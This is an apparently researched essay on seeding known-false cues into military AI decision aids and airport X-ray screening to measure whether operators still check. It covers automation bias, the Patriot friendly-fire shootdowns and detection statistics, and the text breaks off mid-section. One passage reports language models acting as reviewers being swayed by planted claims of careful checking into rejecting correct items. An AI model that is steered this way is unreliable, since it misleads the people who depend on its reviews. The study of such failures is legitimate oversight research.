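# Can deliberate false cues be safely injected into live military operations?

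## Decision aids, lapsed checking and seeded false cues

A decision aid is software that detects, classifies, ranks or recommends, and leaves a person to accept or reject its output. Armed forces use such aids to find possible targets in satellite and drone imagery and to warn of incoming aircraft and missiles. A cue is any output that calls for a response, such as a target nomination or a threat warning. Most cues from a good aid are correct, and the operator's job is to catch the incorrect ones.

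Operators tend to stop checking a decision aid that is usually right. An operator who has approved two hundred correct cues in a row has little reason to open the imagery behind the next one, and the log of approvals doesn't show whether they did. One way to find out is to insert a cue that testers know to be false and see whether the operator rejects it. This seeded cue is a military version of the catch trial, a test item with a known answer mixed into ordinary work. Seeding errors raises few objections in a simulator or an exercise, but more in a live operation, where the crew's decisions can have real effects. No military is publicly known to have seeded errors in an AI aid in the field, so much of the evidence on whether it could be safe must come from older weapons and civilian work.

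### What the aids do and what a check consists of

The best-known current aid is the Maven Smart System, which the US military buys from the software company Palantir. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, describes how it analyses data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. It is attractive because it is fast and needs fewer staff. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven with twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

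The US has used Maven on a much larger scale in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind each target. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so it remains unclear how much Maven contributed to the error.

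Checking a cue means consulting evidence that does not depend on the decision aid's own conclusion, so rereading the aid's confidence score doesn't count. In air defence, such checks are fairly well documented. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, list what an operator weighs when identifying a radar track by hand: its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. For an analyst reviewing target nominations, the equivalent would be to open the source imagery, look at its date, and compare it with a second sensor or with a report that arrived by another route.

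After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", in the words of a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

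A promise of this kind secures a person's presence, which is much easier to verify than whether that person checks anything. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security unless training, design and doctrine also deal with over-reliance.

### Complacency, bias and the evidence on soldiers

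Checking can fail in two overlapping ways. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less because it has usually worked. Automation bias means relying on an aid in place of one's own search for evidence. A complacent analyst never opens the imagery, while a biased one may open it, see a bus, and still accept the label "launcher". Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong cue, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because no cue came.

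A more accurate aid may make matters worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, observes that a commander who wrongly trusts their own judgment may look reckless, whereas one who followed the AI can say they used the best tool available. This incentive would discourage even a fully attentive officer from overruling an aid.

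Some of the clearest cases come from outside the military. In an opinion piece for C4ISRNET, Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. It halted so often, and its messages explained so little, that operators got used to pressing a key to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Six patients received overdoses and three died. A machine that keeps raising meaningless errors is almost the opposite of an aid that is nearly always right, so the parallel is loose, but the operators still came to confirm by reflex.

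There is little direct evidence on soldiers, and the best of it counts against the idea that they are especially prone to over-relying on decision aids. In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave an online task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each. In most of the timed rounds, after answering, they received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as extensively tested in some rounds and as still undergoing testing in others. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all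 aged 25 or under and university-educated, who had done the same task in 2022.

The main result comes from the five easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 AI-advised trials (3.9%), and members of the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those totals include trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could be misled. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI.

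So the cadets followed the AI's mistaken advice about half as often. This should lower confidence that military users are worse than civilians. But the result is weak evidence about complacency, because the advice was wrong about half the time and the survey took a median of 12 minutes, so nobody had the chance to form a habit of trusting it. The design also could not detect errors of omission, and cadets earning a little course credit are quite different from serving operators on a night shift.

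Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser came with a record of extensive testing, which the paper treats as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the adviser's accuracy in the experiment was random, so the record carried no information. The cadets couldn't have known this, but the result suggests that an aid's reputation can influence people regardless of how it is performing that day. The paper also reports that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, and calls this algorithm aversion. For cadets, that is 229 trials out of the roughly 258 in which the AI should have been right. Since cadets averaged 77% in practice without help, the count seems to include many trials in which they already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

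Hay thinks nobody yet knows how much automation bias will affect Army units under the stress of combat. That seems right, and the case for worry rests mostly on history.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The most relevant history is that of the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine of them against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human side of both incidents.

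The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when the Patriot software classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery checked by sending an IFF query and got no answer, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The aircraft's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that might have identified it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The RAF board of inquiry judged that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

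A Patriot interceptor shot down the F/A-18 because of a false track. After the Tornado incident, commanders had ordered launchers kept on standby so that someone could take a second look before any shot. Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion level ordered launchers to ready status, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator halts it, so the order caused a launch. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. Spurious tracks were a familiar problem by then. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, described in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) how operators wondered whether what they saw was real.

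The general who commissioned Hawley's study spoke of the crews' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley agrees that automation bias was at work but warns against blaming the operators too much. Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but this finding never reached the training courses, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. An Army briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), added that officers had become less skilled at tracking everything else in the sky after twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that this focus was badly suited to Iraq, where the nine missile engagements took place amid some 41,000 coalition sorties.

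The two shootdowns are better evidence that an army can teach over-reliance than of how often it occurs, since there were only two and they had many causes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules of engagement, and a test that scored its members individually would have missed the broad classification criteria, the silent IFF and the missing radio equipment. Hawley reports that the Army has since added similar incidents to its training and taught crews how to query a classification, but that errors of the same sort still turn up in operational tests, particularly when events depart from the script. In his experience, people have treated the official requirement of "positive human control" over such systems as satisfied by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

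Distrust of a decision aid can also kill people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with nearly 300 people aboard. According to a 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but a crew under extreme stress reported a military aircraft descending. A military wants its operators to have justified trust, meaning that they rely on an aid as much as its reliability warrants. A test that only rewarded operators for rejecting cues could lead them to trust the aid too little.

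### Kinds of seeded cue

Testers can falsify an aid's output in several ways, which differ in what they measure and in what happens if the test goes wrong.

An invented object is the simplest false cue. The aid reports a launcher in an empty field, but the source imagery still shows an empty field, so an analyst who opens it will see the problem quickly. Any fair test must leave such evidence intact, because if the testers doctor it too, careful and careless operators will both accept the cue. An invented object can still be dangerous, even though there is nothing there to hit. As the F/A-18 case shows, a weapon sent after it may hit something real.

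Putting a wrong label or a wrong location on a real object comes closer to the mistake that destroyed the Tornado. Testers might mark an ordinary fuel truck as a missile launcher, or keep the correct label and shift the coordinates by two hundred metres. This is a harder test, because an analyst who looks will find an object and have to work out what it is. It is also more dangerous, because there may be people in the truck or at the new coordinates.

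Testers can also withhold a real detection, so that the operator has to notice unaided what the aid has already found. This is the only one of the four kinds aimed at errors of omission, which the West Point experiment could not test. It is probably the hardest to defend in live operations, because a real threat stays off the screen for as long as the test runs. To withdraw the test, the testers have to give the crew a genuine warning late, whereas with the other kinds they only have to remove the seeded cue and tell the crew.

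Finally, testers can build a complete fictional case that resembles a finished nomination, with coordinates, imagery, supporting reports and a history. They can then test the whole chain of review, including whether anyone senior to the analyst asks questions. They have to plant a flaw for people to find, such as an image whose date doesn't fit or two reports that share one source. The more realistic the rest of the case is, the more likely it is to convince someone who isn't part of the test.

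### An analysts' office and a missile battery

The stakes depend on how long people have to decide, whether anyone can undo the decision, and who else receives the cue.

If eight analysts receive 400 target nominations a month from an aid that is right 98% of the time, eight nominations will be wrong, or one per analyst on average. (The 98% is an assumption, not a figure for Maven or any other real system.) An analyst who accepts all 50 of their nominations unread will be right 98% of the time and, if the errors fall at random, will receive no wrong nominations in more than a third of months. A supervisor looking at the results would struggle to tell this analyst from a diligent one. At 13,000 targets a month, the pace at the start of the Iran war, the same error rate would produce about 260 wrong ones.

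One seeded cue per analyst per month would double the number of false cues each of them meets. Testers might learn something about who is checking, though how much depends on the statistics of small samples, and the extra false cues could also change how the analysts regard the aid. The immediate physical danger can be low if a nomination waits in a queue for hours and needs further approval before a strike, because testers can watch it and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. But if the list is shared and another headquarters copies the nomination into its own system, removing the original no longer removes the cue, and a test with eight participants now includes others who don't know they are in it. An escape is a seeded cue that someone acts on or passes on as real because withdrawal failed or came too late.

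An air-defence crew has almost none of this slack. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. For ballistic missiles, student slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give total flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi type and six to seven for another. Those are rough figures from a weak source, but some of that time passes before the radar has a usable track, and the crew may have only seconds to decide. An operator can in principle abort a Patriot interceptor in flight, but nobody did so for the F/A-18. An Army board afterwards recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley thought unwarranted.

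The Defense Science Board wanted much better links between Patriot batteries, airborne radar aircraft and AEGIS ships. A fuller picture might well have saved the Tornado, but the same links could carry a seeded false track to every other crew on the network.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a human has to authorise each shot, so testers could in principle delete a seeded track before anyone fired, provided they were faster than a crew drilled to engage early. Automatic mode needs no such authorisation, so a seeded missile track would test whether the crew stops the system from firing. If they didn't, Patriot would launch a real interceptor.

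## What a seeded error measures and how many are needed

Before taking these risks, a commander would need to know what a seeded cue can reveal that a unit's ordinary records cannot. This is easier to work out in the analysts' office, because there are more cues to count.

### Why agreement does not prove checking

Suppose an aid is right 98% of the time and each analyst reviews 50 of its nominations a month. An analyst who checks every nomination and never errs will accept 49 on average, and one who checks none will accept all 50. A supervisor comparing the two would see acceptance rates of 98% and 100%.

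Checkers' own mistakes make the record even harder to interpret. Suppose a conscientious analyst rejects 80% of wrong nominations but also 5% of right ones, perhaps because cloud hid part of the image. If all eight analysts work like this, the team rejects about 26 nominations a month, of which about six are wrong, and judges about 95% of all nominations correctly. A team that approves everything unread is correct on 98%. The careless team has the better accuracy score, although it approves eight wrong targets a month and the careful team approves fewer than two. The careful team rejects more nominations, but an analyst who wanted to look diligent could match its rejection rate by rejecting every fifteenth nomination unread.

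A supervisor often can't calculate these scores, because nobody learns the truth about many of the nominations. When an analyst rejects one, there is usually no reason to find out whether the truck was a launcher, and a strike on an accepted one may destroy the evidence. Investigators establish the facts about some strikes, but mostly those that went badly wrong, which are a poor sample of everyday work.

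Civilian overseers have the same problem. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites an external audit of Viogén, an algorithm that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which EDPS thinks raises questions about how far they were using their own judgment. The concern is fair, but the rate alone can't settle it, because if Viogén were right 95% of the time, officers who judged every case correctly would agree with it just as often.

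*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tried two simpler alternatives to seeding errors, which were to ask people how well they had checked and to infer it from their behaviour. The study gave 36 people with some knowledge of Python six programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not pick up. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Their ratings of thoroughness were a little more informative, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it.

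The researchers also recorded keystrokes, cursor movements, gaze, heart rate and breathing. Gaze, heart rate and breathing did not reliably indicate who would find the defect. People who found it spent a larger share of their time not typing, so a supervisor who took a busy activity log as a sign of care would have been misled. The best indicator was total time, with successful attempts taking 10.8 minutes on average and failed ones 5.8. But some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect, so the gap exaggerates how much longer the successful participants spent looking.

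Regulators can also inspect the arrangements for oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) discuss this in connection with the EU's AI Act in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor can use a checklist to check, for example, whether someone has warned the overseer about trusting the aid too much and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could tick every box while its staff approved everything unread. The alternative is to observe whether overseers detect wrong outputs, but that takes money and experimental expertise, and the results may not carry over from one setting to another. A seeded cue is a small test of this second kind, with the great advantage that the testers know the right answer beforehand and can score the response at once.

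### Hits, false alarms and the response criterion

The obvious score is the catch rate, the share of false cues that operators reject. On its own it can be almost meaningless, since an analyst who rejected 80% of all nominations at random would catch 80% of the seeded ones. Signal detection theory separates how well operators distinguish wrong cues from right ones and how willing they are to reject cues in general. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI.

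Call the rejection of a wrong nomination a hit, and let H be the share of wrong nominations that the analyst rejects. Call the rejection of a right nomination a false alarm, and let F be the share of right ones that the analyst rejects. The theory assumes that every nomination, once the analyst has looked at it, leaves them with some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Wrong nominations produce more of this evidence on average, but the amounts vary, and the two bell curves overlap. The analyst sets a threshold and rejects anything above it. Two numbers then describe the analyst:

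d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. d' is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and a larger d' means the analyst is better at telling wrong from right. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the analyst wants fairly strong evidence before rejecting anything.

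For the conscientious analyst, H is 0.80 and F is 0.05. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, d' is about 2.49 and c is about 0.40. With the same d', a colleague whose c is zero would reject 89% of wrong nominations and 11% of right ones, and a colleague whose c is 1 would reject 60% of wrong nominations and just over 1% of right ones. Anyone who saw only the catch rates of 60%, 80% and 89% would conclude that the three analysts differed in ability, when they differ only in how readily they reject nominations.

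The best threshold depends on how rare errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the calculation for a person working with an autonomous weapon system. In the running example, the odds are 49 to 1 that any given nomination is right. A c of 0.40 is then the best choice only if accepting a wrong nomination is about 18 times as bad as rejecting a right one. A commander who thought it a hundred times as bad should want the same analyst to reject 94% of wrong nominations, even though the analyst would then also reject 17% of right ones. No test can determine which threshold is correct, because that depends on how bad a mistaken strike is compared with a missed launcher.

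An experiment with AI models shows how badly a catch rate alone can mislead. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models rejected over 99% of the errors. But when a correct recommendation came with a longer account of how carefully someone had checked it, the most susceptible model rejected it 96% of the time, up from 58% with no account. A test made up only of planted errors would have given this model a nearly perfect score. The result is weak evidence about soldiers, but a military test that used only planted errors would have the same scoring problem. Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the models named the actual flaw when they rejected a recommendation, which they did in 98% of the catches. Military testers could likewise ask analysts for a reason and count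 a catch only when the reason identifies the planted error.

A live test that seeds only false cues measures H but not F. To estimate F, testers could mix in nominations that they have independently confirmed to be right, or use the rejection rate on all the unseeded nominations as a stand-in. For the conscientious analyst, the stand-in would be 6.5% instead of the true 5%, because a few of the unseeded nominations are wrong, and d' would come out at 2.36 instead of 2.49. That is close enough, but the distortion grows as the aid gets worse.

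The problem is worse for an analyst who never rejects anything, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy, which Chen and colleagues also use, is to add half a rejection to each count and one item to each total. If an analyst has rejected none of 20 seeded cues and none of 980 right nominations, the corrected formula gives a d' of 1.3. This analyst has shown no ability to tell the two apart, and the score is above zero only because one total is much larger than the other. When seeded cues are this rare, testers should publish the raw counts beside any d'.

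### How many seeded cues a test needs

If analysts reject 16 of 20 seeded cues, their catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%, so they might catch only a little more than half of false cues or nearly all of them. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. An analyst who misses one false cue in ten will still catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time, so a clean run of 30 is barely compatible with a miss rate near 10%.

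At one seeded cue per analyst per month, or eight for the team, precision comes slowly:

| Seeded cues | 95% interval if analysts reject 80% | Time needed for the team | Time needed for one analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% to 94% | 2.5 months | 20 months |
| 50 | 66% to 90% | 6 months | 4 years |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 1 year | 8 years |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 4 years | 33 years |

A commander could learn something useful about the team within a year, but hardly anything about a particular analyst before that analyst moved to another post. After one year, each analyst has faced 12 seeded cues. Even if all eight analysts have a true catch rate of 80%, there is a 45% chance that at least one will catch seven or fewer. A commander who retrained or reprimanded the lowest scorer would often be responding to chance rather than to a real difference in skill.

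Changes over time are also hard to detect. Suppose the commander wants to know whether the team's checking has lapsed since the last software update. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, testers would need about 80 seeded cues before the update and 80 after it. That takes about 20 months, and the software has probably changed again by then.

Increasing the number of seeded cues to 100 per analyst per year would change the checking that the commander wants to measure. It would add more than eight cues a month to the 50 real nominations and raise the share of wrong cues on the analyst's screen from 2% to about 16%, so the analysts would in effect be working with a much worse aid.

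These calculations are also optimistic, because they treat every seeded cue as an independent draw. If testers fake one launcher and show it to all eight analysts, they learn mostly about that one fake. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the defect in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another. A catch rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the testers choose, so they need many different ones. An air-defence battery has few operators, and a seeded track that escaped the test could lead to an interceptor launch. It therefore seems very unlikely that a battery could ever collect 100 seeded tracks in live operations.

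### What laboratories found when they planted errors

Most experiments with wrong AI advice come from medicine, where a biopsy or a later scan can confirm the correct diagnosis. In several, researchers planted the errors, much as military testers would.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, ran an early seeded-error experiment without using any AI. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. They worked unaided the first time, and for the other three sessions the researchers told them they were trying out different AI programs. One of the researchers had actually chosen the results and made 12 of the 90 wrong. The researcher labelled four cancer cases normal, and on these the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% unaided to between 21% and 33%, depending on how the supposed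 AI result was presented. The researcher also labelled eight healthy patients abnormal, and unnecessary recommendations for a further scan rose from 51% to between 81% and 86%.

The direction of these effects is fairly clear, but their size is not. After the researchers excluded one participant, each figure for missed cancers came from five people reading four images. The interval was 21.5% to 46.9% for the 33% figure and 19% to 82% for the 51% figure. Participants also accepted false alarms slightly more often when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file (86% against 81%). That fits Hay's point that commanders are safer following a machine when there is a record of its output.

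A larger experiment from the same year found a bigger effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes how 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI suggestion attached, which the researchers had made wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did so 82% and 46% of the time, so experience helped, but wrong suggestions still left them with more incorrect ratings than correct ones.

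A later study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested readers on the real mistakes of a commercial AI tool. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with the tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark and 14 healthy cases in which it had marked something suspicious. On the unmarked cancers, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. On those healthy cases, they correctly cleared 21% unaided and 39% with the tool.

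A false mark from an AI tool gives someone reading a mammogram something specific to inspect and dismiss. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case in which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided. Only two did so with the tool, even though it had marked three spots. The tool had given those spots suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers. When the tool misses a cancer, the reader has no mark to inspect. If targeting analysts behave the same way, they could catch every invented launcher and mislabelled truck and still overlook whatever the aid leaves out. Only a test that withholds a real detection would expose this. Kahn and colleagues suggest that future studies test for such omissions.

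Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the mammography study covered one vendor's software and that its readers had little experience of working with AI. They had therefore had little time to grow complacent, and long-term users might do worse. Readers also always did the aided reading second, so practice may explain part of the improvement on healthy cases. In the earlier chest X-ray experiment, false alarms did mislead readers, so it is too soon to assume that people handle them well.

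Outside radiology, the size of the effect varies widely. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of people checking court documents for debt cases, found only a small tendency to follow wrong AI recommendations.

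The largest of these experiments planted only one error per person. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of five out of ten. A list beside it showed which answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out that the fair mark was eight or, in the other version, two. The researchers attributed the suggestion at random to an AI or a colleague. When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair one if it was attributed to a colleague and 1.6 if it was attributed to an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label added 0.3 points of error, or 22%. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

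The direction of an error can therefore matter as much as its size. In a military setting, analysts might let an aid's overestimate of a threat stand more readily than an underestimate, or the reverse, and testers who seeded only one kind would not find out. The amount of error that remained is more striking, because the list nearly gave the answer. Goulas and colleagues point out that the list made the task easier than real marking, and an analyst with a blurred image and a queue of other nominations has no such list.

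### How a catch rate can mislead

Testers tend to invent errors that they would notice themselves. If the seeded error is a launcher in the middle of a lake, the catch rate will be high but won't measure how well analysts catch the mistakes the aid really makes. A low catch rate is just as uninformative if no analyst could have detected the error from the available imagery. Taib and colleagues avoided the problem by selecting genuine AI errors. A military could do the same if it had a good file of its aid's past mistakes, though the file would include only errors that somebody had already caught.

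Even with realistic items, a miss does not prove that the analyst failed to check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that successful monitoring requires the relevant information to be available and the overseer to notice it and interpret it correctly. An analyst who opened the imagery but misread it needs training, and a reminder to pay attention won't help. In the programming study, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the planted defects and advanced programmers 57%. Testers therefore need to know how people perform on the same items without the aid. The mammography readers missed 61% of the unmarked cancers with the tool, but they also missed 29% of the same cancers without it, so only about half of the misses with the tool can be attributed to the tool.

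People also behave differently when they suspect a test. Bernstein and colleagues excluded their sixth radiologist for seeing through the cover story. Laboratory participants at least know they are in a study, and they see errors far more often than the 2% in the running example. False verdicts accompanied 13% of the chest X-rays and nearly half of the 60 mammograms. In a live unit, an analyst might recognise a seeded cue by an odd file name or a missing entry in its history, and the catch rate would then measure skill at spotting tests. The analyst would probably also tell colleagues about the seeded cue.

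Surprise is the hardest thing to preserve. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some tasks contained an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail. When the very next task contained a hidden defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. These samples are tiny, and overall participants did no better on hidden defects after an obvious one than before it. But if the pattern is real, an error sharpens checking only briefly, and a seeded cue that comes soon after another will make a unit look more careful than it usually is. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier code had performed. Practice may explain some of the gain, but the later scores still partly reflect the earlier tests. Testing can also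 shift the response criterion.

This makes the first seeded cue the best measure of how people ordinarily work, and it suggests using the teachers' experiment as a model. An armed force with a thousand analysts could give each of them one seeded cue, without warning, and estimate the catch rate of the whole force to within about three percentage points, but it would learn almost nothing about any individual. If the office of eight did the same and six analysts rejected their cues, the interval for its catch rate would run from 35% to 97%.

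## Live testing with false items in airports and other civilian work

The idea of hiding test items in live work began with military watchkeepers. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for submarines were less reliable than expected, and psychologists began to study why attention fades on a long watch. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient. The main purpose was to keep operators alert, and a score for each operator was a by-product.

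### Artificial signals on the radar watch

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Artificial signals make targets more common, and whoever inserts them knows when they appear, so the operator can also get feedback. Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, point out that targets are also rare on a sonar watch, that the signals may be weak or brief, and that operators usually get no feedback on their performance.

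The US Army tried a version of the proposal at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 1961 and 1962. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes 14 experiments with about 600 National Guard trainees. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth and watched a ring of 20 red lamps that lit up one after another, so that a point of light seemed to jump around the circle. The signal was a lamp that occasionally failed to light, and the trainee had to press a button in response.

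In the experiment on false signals, 80 trainees kept watch for two and a quarter hours, with 12 real signals an hour. Two groups also had to respond to a separate light that came on 6 or 12 times an hour. A third had to switch off a loud tone 6 times an hour, and a control group had only the real signals. Detection of the real signals fell over time. The extra signals made no significant difference, though the groups that received them did slightly worse than the control group.

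This result contradicted earlier studies, but it is weaker evidence against artificial signals than it seems, because the trainees could easily tell the extra signals from the real ones. The experiment therefore tested whether more stimulation keeps people attentive, not whether realistic fake targets keep them searching. Another of the experiments compared 24 real signals an hour with 6. The higher rate improved detection on the lamp display but not on a dial that was easier to read, which suggests that more frequent targets help mainly when they are hard to see.

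Other measures had clearer effects. Ten-minute breaks kept detection almost constant over a session in which it otherwise fell. Trainees also did significantly better when a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant looked in about four times during the watch and pointed out what they had missed. Feedback from a red or green light after each signal helped a little, but not significantly. Paying trainees 20 cents for each detection improved their performance for only the first 20 minutes. In a later session without pay, they did worse than trainees who had never been paid.

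A commander who only wants analysts to stay alert could therefore start with breaks and visits, which put nothing false into a live system.

### How threat image projection works

Airports now insert false threats into X-ray images of bags to keep screeners (the officers who inspect the images) alert and to score them. The X-ray machines at security checkpoints do this with a function called threat image projection, or TIP. The software picks a random X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item from a library and merges it into the X-ray of a passenger's real bag at a random position, so that the screener sees a single picture.

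A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had projected a false one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the false item, because the bag could still contain a real one. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. If the screener does not respond to a false item within a set time, the system displays a message that they missed a test.

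*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that people who screen checked luggage often work out of sight of the passengers and their bags, so the system can show them a prepared image of an entire bag that does not exist. Testers can check these images for realism beforehand and include harmless bags to get a proper false-alarm rate. At a cabin checkpoint, the screener can see the real bag, so only the weapon can be false.

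EU rules require extra training for screeners whose detection rate on test images falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. If the Fort Bliss result on payments holds for paid professionals, which is far from certain, an airport that introduced a bonus for high scores and later withdrew it could have worse screening than before the bonus.

### Four years of test images at one airport

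Scores with such consequences ought to be reliable. Reliability here is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, so at a reliability of 0.7, 30% of the variation is measurement error. Psychologists usually accept 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual.

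Early tests with false items in cabin baggage did not measure individual screeners reliably. Hofer and Schwaninger followed 333 cabin screeners for seven months, with a test image in about one bag in 50. They compared each screener's score on odd days with the score on even days, and the correlation was only 0.33. For 74 screeners of checked luggage, who saw prepared images of whole bags, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. The cabin screeners had already worked with their image library for several weeks, and most of them detected nearly everything, so their scores differed little. Random placement also made some items much harder to see than others, so luck affected their scores more.

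A much larger study has since given a better result for cabin baggage. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 test events from 728 screeners at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The target rate was one projected item in 2.9% of bags, which implies the screeners looked at about 41 million images.

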